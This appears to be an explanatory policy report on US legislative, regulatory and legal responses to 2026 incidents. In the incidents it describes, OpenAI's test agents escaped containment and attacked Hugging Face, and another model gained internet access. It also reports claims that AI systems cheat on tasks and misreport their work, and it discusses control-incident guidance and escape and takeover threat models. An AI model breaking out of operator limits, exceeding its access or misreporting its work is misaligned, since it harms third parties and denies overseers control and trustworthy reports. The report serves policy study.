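On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced two bills on frontier AI. Such bills take more than two days to write, and one of them, the FRONTIER Act, came from a longer draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had published on 4 June, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The act also had organised support. A press release on Capitol Releases quotes the head of Fathom, a group that wants competing independent verifiers to check AI systems.

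The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It would probably not have covered the attack that drew attention to it, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, using a model that OpenAI had not released.

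Progress then slowed. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would leave stronger state laws in place.

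Birkland's theory calls for organised groups and drafts, and both existed, but by early December Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. This isn't yet evidence against the theory, since the oil-spill law took 17 months. The groups also disagreed about state laws, as they had after the Equifax breach. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. In November, Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not signed on.

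Companies also had proposals ready. Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill based on a framework it had published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model would foreseeably put the public at risk of an imminent disaster, defined as more than $1 billion in losses or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. None of the disclosed incidents did that much damage, but the test concerns future harm, so a small escape could still count as evidence of a larger danger. The draft would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. A few weeks later, Amodei opposed broad federal override of state laws, according to thezvi. The two positions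 are compatible only if the override in Anthropic's draft does not count as "broad".

### What governments did without a new federal law

| Measure after the attack | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's AI safety laws | September 2026 | Binding |
| White House accord with six technology companies | September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Confirmed 30 September 2026 | Investigation under existing law |
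| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | 16 October 2026 | Voluntary |
| California's suit against OpenAI | 16 November 2026 | Claims under existing binding law, with no ruling yet |
| FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills | July to December 2026 | Proposed |

California's new laws are the main binding rules on this list, but they leave large gaps. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours and campaigns for stricter rules, reports that companies still set their own safety standards. Companies still have up to 15 days to report most incidents.

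The accord has a wider reach but less force. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The accord recommends internal and outside auditors. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body, later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses the deadline does not necessarily break the law.

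A fixed date may still help, as it did with the year 2000 repairs, but it only gets an auditor hired and doesn't ensure that the auditor is independent. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, compares private AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies that gave high grades to risky mortgage securities while taking fees from the banks that sold them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests products against independent standards.

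The October guidance fits internal AI research better than most of the laws do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. (The administration calls AI "super intelligence".) It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Unlike the state definitions, this one doesn't require injury or damage.

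National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the guidance also covers near misses, much as aviation does. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. The ten practices include giving agents as little access as possible, using machines only once and sending permitted network traffic through a monitored gateway. Under the guidance, developers should expect agents to find mistakes in these defences, and resume work only when the company's leaders are satisfied with the safeguards.

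The agencies had earlier work to build on in July. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the guidance to the workshop in May and to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Raunak and Cihon's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management* (2026), planned separate projects on attacks against AI systems and on harm from misuse or malfunction, but neither was specifically about agents that escape during training. The later workshop report, summarised in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, added a separate document on that subject. The incidents therefore probably shaped the guidance, while the earlier planning helped the agencies finish it within three months.

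Slides from the same workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), advise against reporting deadlines that leave no time for analysis, and against treating a duty to report as a replacement for the ability to respond. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents in July. A short deadline that starts at discovery would not have reduced that delay, but it could have brought help to the victims sooner afterwards.

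### Old laws, new defendant

Officials can also enforce laws that don't mention AI. In September, the FTC, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed an inquiry into several AI developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the July attack. If that is correct, the attack can't have been the original cause.

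California's suit has a clearer link to the incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, just under four months after the company's disclosure. He claims that inadequate security during testing broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the safeguards and reports it has produced since July.

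The requested fines are small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The complaint mentions more than 80 cases in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each of 80 cases as one violation and fined both named defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. Courts may count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more than the fines.

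The 80 cases came from OpenAI's report to Bonta's office, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also cites the company's warnings about AI-powered attacks as evidence that it knew the danger. Using warnings as evidence gives developers a reason to take them seriously, but it may also make developers more careful about what they write down. Congress dealt with a similar problem before 2000 by limiting the use of readiness statements in lawsuits.

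### Proposals to limit self-improvement

In July 2026, draft laws already existed for disclosure and audits, but limits on self-improvement were less well prepared. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative ideas for American rules on which they said they had spent "the better part of a week". They had already written an international plan, but it assumed that countries would reach an agreement first. More specific proposals appeared over the next four months.

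Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, announced the most restrictive of these in September. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls without human direction. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Employees who disabled safeguards or logs would face criminal penalties. This account comes from Stan (2026), *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, which relies on a summary Khanna shared before introducing the bill.

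The SAFE AI Act would leave more to a regulator. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November, and two of them cited the recent incidents in the announcement (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft that followed. CAISSI, NIST's AI centre (formerly CAISI), could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and release.

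Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop more advanced ones. Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait for itself. A law would also bind its rivals, so a cautious company would not fall behind by waiting. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

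California's government has recommended that companies report every quarter how much of their computing power goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable, and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom, who vetoed the shutdown requirement in 2024, now supports these recommendations. He may have changed his position partly because of the incidents and partly because current models are much more capable.

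| Proposal | What it would limit | What officials would have to define or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna's bill | Recursive self-improvement, until approved | Which systems improve themselves recursively |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Growth in capabilities or in development inputs | Capabilities, inputs and meaningful human oversight |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model for 60 to 90 days | When training ended and which research is exempt |
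| California's cap | Share of computing power | Which work counts as AI doing AI research |

Two other bills address self-improvement less directly. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, with testing by independent organisations. The licence requirement would not cover the model's use inside the company before release. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act would require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and have it audited, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but it has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills, like the SAFE AI Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power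 to block dangerous models.

### The problem of defining self-improvement

A ban needs a clear definition, and without one Lorica isn't sure what it would prohibit. He asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. He says he is generally sceptical of new AI regulation, but this objection doesn't depend on that. Much of the industry would already be breaking the law under the broad definition that Gong and colleagues use, while a company could comply with a ban based on the narrowest definition by having a person press a button once a week.

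*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more or better versions of itself, as iron tools are in making iron. AI researchers have long used AI this way, and the essay opposes rules that treat this use as a danger in itself. But it supports laws to keep people in real control of how companies develop AI. Such laws would be narrower than a ban on AI-assisted research, though a court would still have to decide when human control had become a formality. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose are one possible test.

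Another reply, from Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, is to specify in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they mostly recommend preparations, such as giving the government better information about automated research.

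The other proposals avoid much of the definition problem by limiting something officials can measure, but each has its own measurement problem. A limit on growth in capabilities requires a reliable way to measure how fast they are growing. A legal limit of twice the earlier pace would fall in the middle of the range that METR considered reasonable for Anthropic, and lawyers could argue about it for years.

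Computing power is easier to count, but companies could relabel AI-run research as human research or ordinary product work. Wiblin considers this one of the main drafting problems. A cap on the share also becomes looser as companies grow. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and the state allows it to use 10% for AI-run research. If its computing power triples in a year, the limit rises from 10 units to 30. If each unit also becomes three times as productive, the developer can do nine times as much AI-run research. The state would have to keep lowering the share to hold the amount of research steady.

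A waiting period is easier to enforce than the other limits because inspectors need fewer numbers. They have to establish when training ended and what the company used the model for. But a waiting period restricts only the newest model, and companies would still argue about which work was safety research.

### Waiting for a law to take effect

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but they can't pass AI laws alone. Lau and colleagues put the number of Democratic seats at 56 in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a Senate bill usually needs 60 votes, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats would therefore need four Republican senators to get a bill to Trump, and 11 senators and up to 31 representatives from other parties to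 override his veto. Trump has opposed binding limits, though he might accept some in a larger bill that he needs.

If the SAFE AI Act passed, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. A regulator needs some of that time to hire staff and write standards. The first deadline for software vendors under the SolarWinds order came more than three years after the order.

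METR measures AI progress by task length, the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model can complete half the time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double 4.5 times in 18 months, growing about 23-fold. If the best model could manage an eight-hour task when the law passed, its successors could manage tasks of about 180 hours, or more than a month of full-time work, when most of the law took effect.

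The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Fist and colleagues give seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity, so task length would grow about 6-fold and 12-fold over the same period. All three growth figures are illustrations, and the trend could speed up or stop. Task length also doesn't measure danger. By the time a model can work 23 times as long, its developer may have much better controls, and an agent with access to the wrong system could do serious damage in a few minutes.

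A California law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028 by default, but the state could act sooner in two ways. With a two-thirds majority in both houses, legislators could make the law take effect the day the governor signs it. Laws passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would have to call that session after he takes office in January. He has endorsed binding standards, independent checks, incident reports and shutdown powers, but Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap on computing power for AI-run research.

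## What researchers, staff and forecasters expect

Many people who build AI systems expected trouble from automated AI research well before July 2026. Interviews, an open letter and opinion polls record what they and the public thought. These sources are better evidence of what people feared and wanted than of what companies will do.

### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, after inviting 182. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in August and September 2025, almost a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Seven of the interviewees had written relevant papers, eight came from conference workshops, and ten came through recommendations or personal contacts. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and five came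 from elsewhere.

People who already think about automated AI research were much more likely than other AI researchers to be in the sample. The interviewers looked for dissenters and don't claim to have found a consensus.

According to the paper's abstract, 20 of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues count 14 in the paper's chart who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Claude sorted the transcripts into categories for the charts, and the first author alone identified the wider themes, so nobody measured how often two human readers would have agreed. Both counts are majorities, but neither number should be relied on.

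Participants' reasons included the idea that automated research would make every other AI risk worse (18 transcripts) and the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it (17 transcripts). Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but their employers benefit when investors believe in rapid progress. Academics have the opposite incentive. One PhD student said that people who raise the subject at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

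One company researcher assumed that the length of task AI systems can complete would double every four months, and guessed that 40-hour tasks were about five doublings away, which puts them in spring 2027. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days by September 2026, so the forecast looks reasonable so far.

### Doubts about red lines

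Field and his co-authors defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses it. Participants were split on whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

The first problem is how to write such a rule. One based on a benchmark score is easy to check, but it could flag harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A rule against "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the actual worry but much harder to apply, and one participant pointed out that even an optimising compiler might count. Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic later supported that doubt. Some thought enforcement would require unacceptable surveillance. A former company researcher said that lines drawn too early could block useful work, while those drawn too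 late are "useless when you actually need them".

Sceptics often preferred transparency measures, such as giving outsiders more access to information about internal models and requiring reports on how far AI research is automated. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured such measures, but the main text identifies only five who clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. Both statements can be true, because a person can want both reports and fixed thresholds. Requiring reports also doesn't determine who has to act on them. In the trials of security notices, many operators did nothing after reading a detailed and correct warning.

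### What the employees signed

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The page soon had more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

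The letter asks for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. It says companies may be close to automating AI research and that none of them can easily slow down alone. It warns of a harm that has not happened yet and doesn't mention the attack on Hugging Face, although the attack had made people more willing to listen.

An open letter records only the agreement of people who heard about it and chose to sign, unlike a survey, which asks a defined group of people the same question and records every answer. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

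| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The 90% of Anthropic's staff who did not sign the letter did not necessarily disagree with it. Signing carried little risk there, since the chief executive had signed and the company endorsed the letter, but many of the others may have been busy or may never sign such things. The differences between companies are just as hard to interpret, because Google's total includes people who have nothing to do with frontier AI and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior researchers.

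The signatories also disagreed with one another in personal comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

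The letter is good evidence that more than a thousand insiders, including some of the most senior, were willing to sign a request for preparation. It can't show what the typical employee thinks, or how many signatories would support a particular limit once it affected their own project.

### Polls before and after July

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes the answer options as "too fast", "about right" and "too slow". About eight in ten respondents called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under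 human control.

These numbers seem to show a public alarmed by the summer's incidents. But earlier polls gave similar results.

| Pollster | When | What respondents said |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025 | 80% wanted to keep safety and data-security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", and 9% preferred speed |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Early 2026 | 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI |
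| Fox News | Before July 2026 | 6 in 10 registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, and 6% too slowly |
| Verasight | June 2026 | 89% supported compulsory disclosure of safety tests, and 80% would let the federal government block a system that poses a risk |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% said AI was developing too fast, and 8% too slow |

The Fox News and AP-NORC polls are the most comparable, and they differ by about four percentage points. Fox asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, while AP-NORC asked all adults about its *development*, so even that small difference may come from the question. The polls show no sign of a large change in opinion after July, and most Americans already wanted stronger rules before then.

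Congress had passed no frontier AI law by the summer of 2026. The small number of people who voted on the issue explains this better than a lack of public support, which can't be the main reason if 80% of adults would have accepted slower development in 2025. Wiblin estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against Republicans in November 2026. An incident might make people care more about AI without changing their answers to these survey questions.

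Poll respondents can also support goals that are hard to combine. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, people tended to want slower AI development rather than a complete stop. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A politician could cite the same poll for or against a waiting period. Gallup's question is more useful because it includes a downside, though respondents didn't have to bear it.

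### Would a warning event change much?

People who hope a limited early incident will lead to better controls are relying on several steps all working. The events of 2026 tested most of those steps.

| Step | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A limited incident comes before one that nobody can recover from | Several did, though no agent involved is known to have been building its successor |
| Someone notices it and finds the cause | Hugging Face announced its break-in within days, but Anthropic took months to find its models' first one |
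| People with power become more willing to act | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work, and members of Congress introduced bills |
| They choose a control that fits the danger | OpenAI tightened isolation, but the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the attack |
| The control works and stays in place | Another OpenAI model gained internet access on 20 September |

If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of success and the steps were independent, all five would succeed only about 17% of the time. The 70% figure is invented, and success at one step probably makes success at the next more likely. The example still shows how someone can be fairly optimistic about each step and pessimistic about the result.

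Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that governments would fail to respond properly to an AI incident that served as a warning. His main example was Covid-19, which killed millions of people, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares considered such a ban much easier than stopping dangerous AI research, because far less money depends on the virus work. He therefore saw little reason to expect governments to stop dangerous AI research after a disaster.

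Scientists and governments still dispute where the Covid virus came from, so the pandemic was not the clear warning about laboratory research that his argument requires. An AI incident with detailed logs and an admission from the developer leaves much less room for doubt. OpenAI also stopped valuable training runs in 2026 after its agents caused fairly little damage, which counts against a sweeping version of his claim.

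But Soares was mainly writing about governments, and the record supports him better on that point. By early December, Congress still had not passed a frontier AI law, and none of the rules adopted elsewhere required companies to solve the harder problem of keeping control of systems that build their successors.

Wiblin takes a position between the two. He thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic with a warning about AI, did more than almost anything else to build support in Congress. He guesses that winning over Trump, or enough of Congress to override him, would take another demonstration at least as shocking, perhaps an AI system that seeks power over a long period or, at worst, one that causes a pandemic.

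That guess is plausible but hard to test. If every weak response is taken to mean that the incident was too small, no incident can be evidence against the theory. Waiting for a bigger one is also a terrible plan, as Wiblin recognises. He wants people to draft good laws now, because after a severe shock legislators who know little about AI would be writing rules for a furious public. Research on focusing events also found that prepared proposals did best. The result could still be bad if the only simple proposal available is the wrong one.

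### Agreeing on the trigger in advance

A test result can also trigger security controls before any incident occurs. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued for this in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not. For example, if a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the developer would need strong protection against misuse and theft before deploying it.

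People who disagree about when AI will reach a certain ability can still agree to have protections in place once it does. Someone who thinks the ability is twenty years away expects almost no burden from the promise, and someone who expects it next year gets protection in time. The companies' capability thresholds work this way.

The argument holds only if a test detects the ability before it causes harm, a safeguard is ready when the test comes back positive, and the developer keeps its promise even when doing so is expensive. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards against weapons misuse did well on all three conditions because the company switched them on while the danger was still uncertain. Developers have met the conditions less well for automated AI research. Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had reached the threshold for this ability, OpenAI had not worked out its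 safeguards for the Critical level, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

That last event is the most damaging to Karnofsky's scheme, which needs promises that hold up under competition. It shows that a company which can rewrite its own promise may do so when keeping it becomes harder. That is a reason to put the promise into a law or contract, but it doesn't show that agreements in advance are useless. Chan and colleagues propose something similar for governments, which would prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They also warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers by slowing down every company except a favoured one.

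Both kinds of trigger can be used together. Tests are better for abilities researchers know how to measure, while incidents reveal failures nobody thought to test for. The July attack was partly such a failure, since the agents were in an environment that was supposed to contain them.

### How soon?

Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, wrote in September 2026 that some tentative extrapolations have AI systems automating months-long AI research projects in mid-2028. They expect AI systems to automate most AI research within a few years and think the possibility of full automation in that time should be taken seriously.

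These forecasts assume that recent trends continue, and the paper lists several things that could slow progress. A large training run can take three months or more, however quickly an AI system designs it. There may be too little internet text to sustain even the current pace after 2028, although models can learn from data they generate themselves. AI systems still cheat on tasks and misreport their work. The authors judged that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen within months, but were probably getting close.

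Some of the authors work for companies that gain from high expectations, but Hinton and Bengio are academics and signed the same assessment. The forecast date matters less than how it compares with the time needed to prepare. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, at about the forecast date. The authors argue that legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up and would come too late if work began only after the dangerous abilities arrived. They therefore recommend emergency plans and war games now, along with compulsory reporting from inside the companies.

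An older forecast can soon be tested. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with supporting forecasts, including one on security. As Field and colleagues summarized it for their interviewees, AI systems start 2027 able to do research tasks under human direction, and during that year learn to improve themselves faster than people can follow. The starting point was a good prediction, since by autumn 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research work while people still supervised it. The rest of the scenario is a much stronger claim, and nothing so far confirms it.

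The scenario has China steal the weights of a leading American model in early 2027, so it is too soon to judge its security forecast. No such theft is publicly confirmed, though Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights. A company might not notice a theft, or might not disclose it. Most of the incidents that became public in 2026 instead involved AI agents breaking out of containment. A developer that had prepared only for theft would still have been exposed to the incidents in July.

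### Sincere words and competitive pressure

After the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such statements could be sincere, though many people doubt them when they come from someone who is racing to build the technology. In Conitzer's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both developers would prefer that neither started recursive self-improvement, but both start anyway. A sincere developer and a cynical one could therefore sign the same letter and then behave the same way.

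Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In Field's interviews, a startup founder doubted that companies could afford to keep their best models to themselves when they "need to raise another $20 billion every year". A professor in the same interviews expected companies to remove people from the research loop once people became the bottleneck.

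A company also gives up very little by asking for coordination, and a leading company may even benefit if the eventual rules are harder on its rivals. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. OpenAI's shelved release and Anthropic's delayed training run were probably bigger sacrifices than the 14-day waiting period. But even these were made while rivals were also under pressure to be careful. Nobody has yet seen what one of these companies would do if it were about to fall behind and only a safeguard were holding it back.
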